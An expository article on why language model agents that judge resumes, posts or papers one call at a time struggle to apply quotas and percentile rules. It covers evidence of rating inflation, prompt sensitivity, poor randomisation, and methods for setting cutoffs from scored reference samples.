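# How language model agents apply quotas and percentile rules when they judge cases one at a time

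## Why one case cannot show where it ranks

A language model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, and acts on the answer. Employers, universities and online platforms use these agents to judge cases in bulk, often with instructions to select a share of them, such as accepting the top 10% of applicants or flagging the worst 5% of posts. These instructions are population-relative, meaning that the correct outcome for one case depends on the other cases. The pool is all the cases the instruction applies to, including those still to come.

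Suppose an employer uses software to screen resumes and tells it to pass the top 10% of applicants on to a phone interview. For each resume, the software makes a new call to the model, sends the job posting, the resume and the instruction, and records a yes or a no. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a similar setup without the quota in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, where fourteen models each received one posting and one candidate profile per call and answered yes or no to a callback. The model receives nothing from earlier calls unless the software sends it. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, in *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a program has to resend any earlier exchanges the model should take into account.

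When the model judges resume 412, its input contains only that resume, the job posting and the words "top 10%". Without the 411 earlier resumes or the later ones, the model can't determine whether the candidate is in the top tenth. Even an excellent candidate could fall outside it if enough of the others were better.

### Four kinds of instruction, and a similar-looking one

A fixed count, such as twenty resumes, passes 10% of a pool of 200 but only 5% of a pool of 400. The right bar therefore depends on how many people apply as well as on how good they are. When cases arrive one after another, a hard cap can also be used up before the best ones arrive. With a fixed share, such as the top 10%, the number of places grows with the pool. To apply it, a judge needs one fact about the pool, the score that a tenth of the cases reach or exceed.

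A percentile label, such as "this essay is at the 83rd percentile", only reports a case's position. The judge needs the whole distribution to assign one, since a case may fall anywhere in it. But there is no limited number of places, so a wrong label on one essay takes nothing away from another. A full target distribution sorts every case into grades in set proportions, say 10% A, 25% B, 40% C, 20% D and 5% F. That requires four cutoffs, and an error in one also affects the next grade. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built Attune, a scoring system whose users can redraw the target distribution of scores and have the system rescore the records to fit it.

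A base rate looks like a quota but works differently. "About 5% of posts break the rule" means that a post has about a 5% chance of breaking the rule before the moderator reads it. Those odds are 1 to 19, so the text has to favor a violation by more than 19 to 1 before a violation is more likely than not. A moderator who reasons correctly may therefore flag no posts if the evidence in them is weak, and should flag none if today's posts all follow the rule. Under "flag the worst 5%", the moderator flags five posts in every hundred in both cases.

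An agent can apply a base rate to a single case, unlike a quota, because the correct adjustment is the same for every case. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how well models make this adjustment. Six base models (trained only to predict text) and their post-trained versions (trained further to act as assistants) judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log odds by ln 16, about 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by less than this and most of the post-trained models by more, so models misjudge even a number that they could, in principle, use on a single case.

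### What the rule needs and the call lacks

Suppose that the agent gives each case a score *s*, higher being better, and let F(*s*) be the share of the pool that scores *s* or lower. To accept the top fraction *q* of the pool, the rule is:

accept if F(*s*) ≥ 1 − *q*

For the top 10%, *q* is 0.1, and a resume passes if at least 90% of the pool scores no higher than it does. The lowest score that satisfies the rule is the cutoff. (Ties can spoil this. If a quarter of the pool shares the highest score, the choice is between accepting 25% and accepting nobody.)

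A call that judges one case can produce that case's score, *s*, but not F, the distribution of scores in the pool. A case drawn at random is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last, and learning its score changes those odds only if the judge already has some belief about F.

Database researchers have built this difference into their definitions. *Semantic Operators* (2024) defines table operations that a language model carries out from plain-language instructions. The filter operation keeps each row that satisfies a condition, and its reference method makes one model call per row. The top-k operation returns the *k* best rows in order, and it is defined by comparing pairs of rows, since each row on the list has to beat the ones below it. Systems that can only run the model row by row do not support ranking. *ListK* (2026) gives the example of a top-k query that sorts a whole table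 of resumes by fit with an open role. A screener that is told to "pass the top 10%" but receives one resume at a time is running a filter, although its instruction describes a top-k.

The agent will still answer, but it has to assume something in place of F, and that assumption can come only from training and from the prompt. The effect of training is visible when the prompt stays the same. In the callback experiment by Gao and colleagues, every model had the same wording and the same profiles, yet among the four models released in 2026, the share of candidates called back ranged from 49% for Qwen3.5-397B to 78% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back 91%. The prompt named no quota, so none of these rates is wrong, but an employer who wanted to call back 10% would start from a very different threshold with each model.

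Prompt wording also changes how strictly a model judges, by an amount that depends on the model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that label items safe or unsafe. When a lenient rubric replaced a strict one, Claude Haiku changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5%, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as intended. Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), four of seven models shifted their decisions toward the recorded outcomes of past cases. The experiments detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, but they measured an average, in which opposite shifts on different requests could have canceled out.

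The requested share also isn't enough to determine the cutoff, which depends on how the scores are distributed. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judge models that rate how likely an answer is to be correct. The Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 to accept only 35% of answers. At those thresholds, most rejected answers were ones the judge had rated as probably correct.

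### A pool stronger or weaker than the agent assumes

Suppose applicant quality is normally distributed and the agent measures it perfectly, so that any error comes from assuming the wrong distribution for the pool, not from misjudging resumes. A cutoff meant for the top 10% then lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of the pool the agent assumes.

If the real pool is half a standard deviation stronger than that, the same cutoff lies only 0.78 standard deviations above the real mean, and about 22% of applicants pass. Out of 1,000 resumes, the employer receives about 217 instead of the 100 it wanted. If the real pool is half a standard deviation weaker, the cutoff lies 1.78 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% pass, or roughly 37 people. These percentages are acceptance rates, the share of the pool that the agent actually accepts rather than the share it was supposed to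 accept.

In general, write *z* for the assumed cutoff (1.28 for a 10% quota), *d* for the distance by which the real mean exceeds the assumed one, and *r* for the real spread divided by the assumed spread. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

acceptance rate = 1 − Φ((*z* − *d*) / *r*)

The spread matters as much as the mean. Even if the agent has the mean exactly right, about 20% of cases pass when the real pool is one and a half times as spread out as the agent assumes, and about 4% pass when it is three quarters as spread out.

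Small quotas suffer most in proportion, as the same half-deviation shift shows when the formula runs over several of them:

| Share the employer wants | Share accepted if the pool is weaker | Share accepted if the pool is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 10% | 4% | 22% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

The stronger pool inflates the share selected by about two fifths when the quota is one half, and more than triples it when the quota is 1%. For a moderator who flags the worst posts, it is a weaker pool that produces too many flags.

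### Ordering and placement

The agent in that example ranked every applicant correctly but still missed the quota by a factor of two. Its error was in placement, not ordering. Ordering is how well an agent's judgments rank cases from worst to best. Placement is where its scores lie relative to the cutoff, regardless of how well it orders the cases.

Suppose a screener scores resumes from 1 to 10 and the employer passes everyone with an 8 or higher. Adding two points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but every resume that had a 6 or 7 would now pass. If all the scores had been 6 or 7, every decision would change.

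Differences of that size occur between real models. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models scored 200 papers that a venue had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. Claude and OpenAI's model each gave the accepted papers a median score of 6 and the rejected papers a median of 4. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. All three models scored the accepted group significantly higher, but with a cutoff of 7, the median accepted paper would pass under Gemini and fail under the other two.

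Shifts like these do not change which cases pass the rule F(*s*) ≥ 1 − *q*. F is the distribution of the agent's own scores, so when every score rises by two points, F shifts with them and the same tenth of the pool passes. If someone supplies the right F, the agent therefore only has to order the cases well. An agent that sees a single case must also work out where that case falls in the pool, which the case alone does not show.

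Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, has had names for a closely related pair for decades. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to the question of when language models act. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of suitable candidates that the screener accepts, and FA the false-alarm rate, the share of unsuitable candidates that it accepts. The function z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

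sensitivity *d′* = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion *c* = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

A screener that accepts 84% of suitable candidates and 16% of unsuitable ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. If all its scores rise by one standard deviation and the cutoff stays the same, it accepts 98% of suitable candidates and 50% of unsuitable ones. Its sensitivity is unchanged, but its criterion falls to −1. If half of the pool is suitable, the overall acceptance rate rises from 50% to 74%.

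A good record of agreement with human judges therefore does not determine where to set the threshold. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, states that for language model judges in general, correlation does not calibrate a numeric score or a new operating point. The difference between correlation and calibration is large enough to matter in peer review, where Huang and Zhou (2026) measured the two separately in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*.

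### Why parallel copies cannot coordinate

An employer with 1,000 resumes will often run many of the calls at once. In effect, a separate copy of the agent handles each call, and about a hundred of the copies should answer yes. No copy can find out how many others already have.

The copies could roughly meet the quota without communicating if each accepted its resume with a probability of 10%, whatever the resume contained. That would yield about 100 acceptances, give or take ten, but without the judgment the employer wanted. Models are also poor at choosing at random with set probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per independent call, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at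 A, and the other five models were also far from an even split.

In the same study, eleven models tried to draw numbers from fifteen stated probability distributions. When each number came from an independent call, ten of the eleven failed the statistical test for all fifteen. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's ability to correct for numbers it has already written in the response. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that a shared history or a single long response brought the output closer to a uniform distribution, though not to a bell-shaped one, and made values depend on their place in the sequence.

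These tasks call for random choice rather than assessment of quality, so they do not measure how a screener would handle a quota. Zhao and colleagues' model of independent calls is still useful here. With a fixed prompt, the answers behave like draws from one fixed distribution. More calls shrink the random scatter toward zero but do not bring that distribution closer to the target. The screener whose pool is half a standard deviation stronger than it assumes would accept around 22 of 100 resumes, and almost exactly 22% of 10,000. Copies of one model with one prompt also share the same mistaken F, so their errors do not cancel as the errors of many different reviewers might.

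Two equally good candidates may compete for one remaining place, with a separate copy of a model judging each. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely output every time. At that setting, two copies given the same resume should return the same answer, so either both candidates get the place or neither does. To coordinate, the copies need shared information, such as a running tally or a cutoff calculated from the pool.

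### Three ways of showing cases, and five views

In separate scoring, the model scores each case in a call that shows no other case. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) applies this strictly. The model scores each resume against a rubric, and the software compares two resumes only afterwards, by checking which score is higher. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), the model rates each CV alone from 0 to 100. The software then uses a threshold to label the CV "fit" or "not fit", and it also ranks the CVs within their pool to find the top *k*. It can label a CV as soon as it has that CV's score, but it cannot rank the CV until it has scores for the whole pool.

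In pairwise comparison, the model sees two cases and picks the better one. In batch judgment, it sees several together and scores them, ranks them or selects among them. Chopra and colleagues favor comparison, arguing that "scoring is inherently comparative" because how soon a patient should get treatment depends on who else is waiting. In their example, GPT-4.1 gave two casualties the top severity score of 4, while clinicians had given one a 4 and the other a 2.

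Seeing a few other cases does not show where a case ranks in the whole pool. Even with flawless judgment, the better of two random resumes is in the top tenth of a large pool only 19% of the time, and the best of five only 41% of the time. Sending cases through a batch API does not help, because the model still scores each case separately. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once, names content moderation among its uses, and handles every request independently at half the standard price.

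There are five views of how an agent should carry out a population-relative instruction, and they differ mainly in where the knowledge of the pool comes from. The first is to state the quota in the prompt and rely on the model's estimate of what a typical pool looks like. The second is to score cases separately, measure the distribution of scores, and set the cutoff with ordinary software. The third is to compare cases in pairs and build a ranking from the results. The fourth is to give the model several cases at once, so that it has part of the pool available when it judges. The fifth is to replace the quota with a written standard and accept every case that meets it, whatever share of the pool that is.

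## Stating the quota in the prompt and relying on the agent's sense of the pool

The simplest way to apply a quota is to write it into the prompt and let the model decide whether each applicant falls within it. The software doesn't need a second pass over the pool, so every applicant gets an answer as soon as the resume arrives, and all the calls can run at once.

The case for doing this rests on an analogy with experienced people. An admissions officer in her tenth year can read the first application of the season and make a fair guess at whether it belongs in the top tenth, because she has seen nine earlier pools and pools tend to resemble each other. A language model has read far more resumes, essays and papers than she has, along with many people's judgments of which ones were good. Training may therefore have given it a usable estimate of F, the distribution of scores in the pool. A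 prompt can then adjust that estimate with local details, such as the fact that most applicants are recent graduates. If the resulting estimate had the right mean and spread, the placement errors calculated above would disappear.

Peer review is an easy test of whether an agent can apply a quota using its own sense of the pool. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, accepts about 30% of submissions and publishes the reviews and scores of both accepted and rejected papers, so models should have a better sense of this pool than of most others.

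### How well models know the pool of papers

Some results support the analogy. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR papers. For each paper, it held out one human reviewer and measured how far that reviewer's score and each model's score were from the average of the other reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the held-out humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. But because the measure averages distances, a cautious reviewer who gave every paper a middling score could do fairly well on it, while a 10% quota depends on the papers that are far from the middle.

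A more direct test is to ask models where a paper ranks. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions, so no model could have read the outcomes. After each review, the model estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. The main sample had 24 papers, eight each from the low, middle and high bands of human ratings. Only 16% of all submissions fall in the high band, so the sample is stronger than the pool, and a judge who knew the pool and agreed with the human ratings would give these papers a median percentile of about 57. GPT-6.1 Sol's median was 56.5, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were both at 58. Claude Opus 5.5's median was too low, at 45, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was far too high, at 75.

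A model that calls nearly every paper slightly above average will get the middle of the pool right and still be unable to find its top tenth, so the three medians that look right don't show that those models knew the pool. The two GPT models seem to have been doing this. Guo also gave the models 24 papers that had won best-paper or similar awards at leading conferences. Excluding papers that a model recognized, GPT-6.1 Sol's median percentile for the award winners was again 56.5, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59. Claude Opus 5.5's median rose only from 45 to 51, while Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 58 to 77.

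The three models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* had similar trouble picking out the top papers. ICLR 2026 selected 224 of some 13,700 submissions for oral presentation, fewer than 2%. Human reviewers gave these papers a median rating of 6.5, clearly above the 5.33 for ordinary accepted papers. None of the three models rated the two groups significantly differently, although all three could tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

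### Telling a model to be strict

Rating inflation is the best-known fault of model reviewers, and the obvious remedy is to tell them to be strict. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-5-mini with 1,441 papers, 991 from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022, another large machine learning conference. The model was told to be critical and was given more help than a stated quota would provide. For every possible rating, the prompt included an anchor, a paper to which all the human reviewers had given exactly that rating. The model was to assign a rating only if the new paper was better than that rating's anchor.

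The model's average rating was still 6.86, against 5.70 from human reviewers. To see how this would affect decisions, the researchers set a threshold of 5.0, the human rating that at least 95% of ordinary accepted ICLR papers reach, and applied it to the model's ratings. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, 479 (95.8%) passed. The threshold is lenient, and some rejected papers would also pass it on their human scores, but stopping only 21 of 500 makes it nearly useless as a filter.

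The inflation was greatest for papers that humans rated low. Papers with an average human rating of 3.5 gained 2.48 points on average, while those with 7.5 lost 0.34. The model rated most of the pool between 5 and 8, so subtracting a constant from every rating would not have corrected the distortion.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the instructions on the ICLR papers. One version dropped the anchors. Another told the model to review as the most critical member of a top program committee and to "assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed". The ratings came out as follows:

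| Prompt | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With anchors | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| Without anchors | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Tough reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

The tough prompt's effect on acceptances depends on the cutoff. If a paper needs an 8 to pass, the share accepted falls from 50% with anchors to 7% with the tough prompt. If a 6 is enough, the share barely changes, from 82% to 80%. A venue that wanted to accept 30% of papers couldn't do so with any of the three prompts. With the tough prompt, lowering the cutoff one step, from 8 to 6, raises the share accepted from 7% to 80%, because nearly three quarters of the papers are tied at 6.

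Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, tried the same remedy on models that answer only "accept" or "reject". ICLR had accepted half of their test papers and rejected the other half, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B accepted almost everything and correctly rejected only 0.9% of the papers ICLR had rejected. Telling it to be critical and to prefer rejection when uncertain raised that figure to 4.3%.

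The same instruction had a much larger effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which went from rejecting 33.3% of the papers that ICLR had rejected to rejecting 75.7%. Its overall acceptance rate fell from about 68% to about 25%, which is close to a 30% quota, but it chose papers almost at random. With the instruction, it accepted 26% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 24% of those that ICLR had rejected.

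Examples in the prompt changed the acceptance rate even more. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B two rejected papers before the one it had to judge, its acceptance rate dropped from 99% to about 2%. With one accepted and one rejected paper, it was 37%. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of chance in both cases. The prompt changed how severely the two older models judged papers, but not how well. Newer models rank papers better. In *Style over Substance?*, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time.

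### Lenient and severe models

Some models inflate ratings and others rate below human reviewers, so a standard warning in the prompt may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same review instructions and 898 papers from three conferences with ten-point scales. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers above the human average at all three, by 1.50, 1.81 and 2.43 points. GPT-5.4 rated them below it at ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4-mini was below it at all three. A "be critical" instruction that helps with Llama would push GPT-5.4 further from the human reviewers at those two ICLR conferences.

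Severity also varies among models from the same company. In Guo's study, reviewers rated papers from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 on the side of acceptance. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the main sample. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave one to 82% of the papers. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5, and 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. Google's models also became more severe, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 33% for Gemini 4 Argon and 8% for the other two Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 29%.

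These samples are small, but the drop also appears in larger ones. On 183 submissions drawn at random, Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 10%. Ninety-five papers moved off the accept side and none moved onto it.

The same model can accept very different shares of papers depending on the form of the input. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 accepted 50% of the ICLR papers when it read extracted text, 74% when it saw images of the pages, and 10% when it ran as a coding agent that could open both. It ranked the papers nearly equally well in all three setups. These acceptance rates are from after the researchers adjusted the cutoffs wherever that improved accuracy.

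### Stating the acceptance rate outright

None of the prompts discussed so far stated what share to select. Guo tested one that did, on models from 2026. The study's usual prompt included a sentence stating that "most submissions are not accepted" and warning against both inflating and deflating scores. For this test, Guo replaced that sentence with one that gave ICLR's acceptance rate as about 30%, and asked for ratings such that roughly the top 30% of submissions would receive a 3 or a 4. The new instruction was explicitly population-relative, but each call still showed the model only one paper.

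| Prompt | Accepted by Opus 4.6 | Accepted by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Most submissions are not accepted" | 82% | 12% |
| No sentence about acceptance | 95% | 21% |
| "Roughly the top 30%" | 92% | 12% |
| First prompt, with a shorter system prompt | 57% | 12% |

With the quota in the prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 22 of the 24 papers and Opus 5.5 accepted three. Going by the human scores, about ten of the 24 belong in the top 30% of all submissions, which is more than 30% of the sample because the sample leans toward well-rated papers. Opus 5.5 accepted the same share as it had without the 30% figure, and Opus 4.6 moved further from the target than it had been under the vaguer warning.

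The last row of the table shows the effect of a change unrelated to quotas. Guo replaced the long system prompt of Claude Code, the program used to run the models, with "You are a helpful assistant." This changed Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points, more than the quota did.

An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, responded even less to a stated rate. In Konan and colleagues' main test of the model, the prompt said that ICLR accepts around 30% of papers, but the model accepted 99.9% of the papers it judged. The 30% was given as a base rate and not as an instruction to accept a set share, but it was an equally clear hint that most answers should be "reject".

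The percentile estimates help explain what goes wrong. A model aiming for the top 30% should accept only papers it places above the 70th percentile. For twelve of the models, Guo worked out the percentile that separated a 2 from a 3 under the usual prompt. Opus 4.6 accepted papers above its 42nd percentile, so by its own estimates it would accept more than half of all submissions, despite a prompt stating that most are rejected. The later Opus versions drew the line between the 52nd and 58th percentiles, and none of the twelve models reached the 70th.

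With the Gemini models, the line was not the main trouble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew it at nearly the same point, around the 60th and 62nd percentiles, yet one accepted 79% of the papers and the other 8%. They disagreed about where the papers stood, with median percentiles of 75 and 56.5. So a model can misplace the bar within the pool it imagines, or misplace the case, and a yes or no doesn't reveal which has happened. (Setting a separate percentile cutoff for each version is one possible repair, which belongs with the later comparison of scoring methods.)

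The test covers only two versions of one model family and two dozen papers, and another model might respond better. But the pool was well documented, the quota was familiar and the instruction was explicit, and the answers still missed the quota in both directions.

### Saying yes one time in ten

An agent that can't tell where a case ranks might use the random method mentioned earlier, treating a 10% quota as a 10% chance. Models do this badly even in the simplest version of the task. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability *p* and "0" otherwise, and made 100 independent calls for each value of *p*. When *p* was 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls instead of about 45%. It almost never answered "1" when *p* was below one half and almost always did when *p* was above it. Raising the temperature to its maximum, which should make the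 choices more random, made essentially no difference, and all seven of the other models tested showed the same pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored "sun" when told to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability. When the requested share of "sun" was 49%, however, the model never chose it, so the small change in the requested share overrode a strong preference. An agent that handled a 10% acceptance quota this way would reject every applicant.

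Models failed to follow the right proportions even when they understood the task. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments had gone to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. All five models tested reasoned correctly that the fragment should go to A with a probability of 40%, but they nearly always picked B.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of random sampling, described earlier, included a similar coin flip in which 1 should come up 70% of the time. Over 1,000 independent calls, seven of the eleven models missed that rate by 29 to 32 percentage points, about the error a model would make by answering 1 every time. One model came within two points and passed, but it failed on the other fourteen distributions tested.

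With more than two options, the errors become harder to predict. In another of their tasks, six models wrote short descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call, and the prompt listed the target share of the population for each group. GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people, whose target was 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian, against a target of 6.5%. Llama-4-Scout made 97% of the people it described women. Four of the six models never produced anyone from the smallest group, whose target was 3.4%. An agent told to select a few percent of cases could likewise select none.

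Putting several decisions into one call brings the totals closer to the requested rate. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at once, the first still followed the step, but the second tended to compensate, and at *p* = 0.49 it was almost always a 1. With ten answers per call, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall share of 1s was close to *p*. The answers still weren't random, because the models were fitting them to a running count. At *p* = 0.15, most models produced exactly one 1 in nearly every set of ten, where random draws would often give none, two or three.

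An agent with access to a computer can run a line of code that draws a random number. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced correct distributions when explicitly asked to use code. The larger problem is that a random draw ignores how good the applicants are. If about 100 of 1,000 applicants get through this way, only about ten of them will be among the best 100, and the other 90 or so places will go to people who should not have had them.

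Without information about the pool, an agent can be sure of meeting a quota *q* only if it accepts every case with probability *q*, regardless of the resume. Let *g*(*s*) be the probability that the agent accepts a case with score *s*. The acceptance rate is the average of *g*(*s*) over the pool, and it has to equal *q* in every possible pool. In a pool where every case has the same score *s*, the acceptance rate is *g*(*s*), so *g*(*s*) must equal *q*. This holds for every score. If the agent instead gives strong resumes a 30% chance and weak ones 5%, the acceptance rate depends on what share of the resumes are strong.

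A more sensible agent might say yes to a resume only if it is more likely than not to be in the top tenth. This selects on merit but picks too few applicants. Suppose the agent knows the pool's distribution exactly, quality is normally distributed, and the agent's assessments correlate at 0.7 with true quality. An applicant then has to look 1.83 standard deviations better than average to have more than a 50% chance of being in the top tenth, and only 3.4% of applicants do. If the correlation is 0.5, the share is about 0.5%. The weaker the evidence in each resume, the fewer people a careful agent will name, even though the employer still has 100 interviews to fill.

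### What better wording can fix

The wording of a prompt can move an agent's cutoff a long way, sometimes to the right place. Guo cites a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which adding guidance from area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee decisions, cut the average gap between a model's scores and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The correlation between the two rankings hardly changed, going from 0.377 to 0.387, so the guidance brought the model's scores closer to human scores without much improving how it ranked the cases.

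Qin and colleagues could see that 0.20 was an improvement because they had the human scores. An employer with a new pool has no such scores to compare with. A prompt can include facts about the pool if somebody has gathered them, but "top 10%" specifies only how many to take, not how good the others are.

The employer could still tune the prompt by trial and error, running it on 200 randomly chosen resumes and making the wording stricter or milder until about 20 pass. This can work as long as the model and the applicants stay the same. But the knowledge of the pool then comes from the 200 resumes rather than from the model's reading, and the employer could adjust a numerical cutoff in finer steps than the wording allows.

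## Scoring cases separately and setting the cutoff from measured scores

An employer willing to run 200 resumes through the model to tune a prompt could instead remove the quota from the prompt. The model then only scores each resume, and ordinary software compares the score with a cutoff to decide who passes. The model is needed for scoring because someone or something has to read each resume, but software can find the score that a tenth of the resumes reach by sorting the scores. The employer can also see the cutoff, and if they decide to interview 8% instead of 10%, the software can look up the new one without calling the model again.

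If the whole pool has already arrived, the software can score every case, rank them and select from the top. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* with an image model that marks the center of the action in frames of surgical video. A second model scores how likely each mark is to be correct, and the software keeps the highest-scoring 80% of frames from each operation, so with 100 frames per operation it keeps exactly 80.

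### Measuring the cutoff on a reference sample

Often the employer wants to answer applicants before the last one has applied. The software then needs an estimate of the cutoff, which it can get from a reference sample, a set of cases drawn at random from the pool and scored in advance. The procedure for a 10% quota is:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the scoring scale and settings such as temperature.
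2. Draw 400 resumes at random and score each one in its own call.
3. Sort the scores and take the 40th highest as the cutoff.
4. Accept every new resume that scores at or above the cutoff.
5. Keep a count of the share accepted and compare it with 10%.

The cutoff will be slightly off because another 400 resumes would have given a slightly different 40th score. For a target share *q* and a sample of *n* cases, the standard error of the acceptance rate is approximately

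√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

| Resumes in the sample | Standard error for a 10% target | Range of acceptance rates, 19 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percentage points | 5% to 16% |
| 400 | 1.5 percentage points | 7% to 13% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 percentage points | 8.5% to 11.5% |

As long as few scores tie, this error doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how well the model judges resumes. A cutoff set from even 100 scored resumes is usually more accurate than one based on a guess about the pool that is off by half a standard deviation. In the earlier example, a guess that far off let through 22%.

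Smaller quotas need larger samples. With 400 cases and a 1% quota, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, or half the quota. With a 10% quota, the same sample gives a standard error equal to 15% of the quota. Reaching that relative precision for the 1% quota would take about 4,400 cases.

The count in the last step shows whether the cutoff still works. If it does, about 40 of the next 400 applicants should pass. Chance variation in both the reference sample and the new applicants gives that count a standard deviation of about 8.5. A count of 50 is unremarkable, but 60 suggests that the applicants or the model's scores have changed.

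### When too many cases share a score

The procedure fails if the scores are too coarse. If a third of the resumes get 10 out of 10, no cutoff can select the top 10%, however large the reference sample is.

Language models often give many cases the same score. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026), nine models answered yes-or-no questions and stated their confidence as a number. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the median number of distinct confidence levels was six, and a median of 58% of cases shared the most common level. The scores often ordered cases well despite being coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that quality ratings were crowded near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only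 about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

Asking for a more precise number does not reliably help. When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tested. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o scored the two responses in each pair separately. The two scores tied in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

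A better source of detail is the set of probabilities that the model computes before it outputs a score. Software normally keeps only the most likely number. A probability-weighted score averages all the possible numbers instead, using the formula in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026):

*s* = Σ *p*(*y*) · *y*

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of the number *y*. Suppose the most likely score for each of two resumes is 8, with a probability of 60%. If the remaining 40% is on 9 for one resume and on 7 for the other, their weighted scores are 8.4 and 7.6, so they no longer tie.

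The extra digits contain information about the order. Among pairs that tied on GPT-4o's most likely score, the weighted scores favored the better response about 72% of the time. The method works less well if the model explains its reasoning before it scores, because the explanation concentrates the probability on fewer numbers. In one of the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, explaining first cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%.

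*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined probability weighting with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs on which separate scores conflicted with a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, although some ties remained. The main obstacle is access to the probabilities, which seven of the nine models in the study by Sun and colleagues did not expose.

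Averaging repeated calls works with any model whose answers vary. Calls that return 7, 8 and 8 average 7.67, which a single call on a whole-number scale couldn't return. Averaging also removes some of the random noise from the ordering. The software has to average the same number of calls for the reference sample and the new cases, because averages of three calls are less spread out than single scores and so have a different cutoff.

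If the model returns the same number every time, each call has to use a different question. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten sub-questions about each case and combined the answers with a regression. The median number of distinct score levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% of cases to 3%. The method required ten calls per case and labeled examples to fit the regression, and it improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

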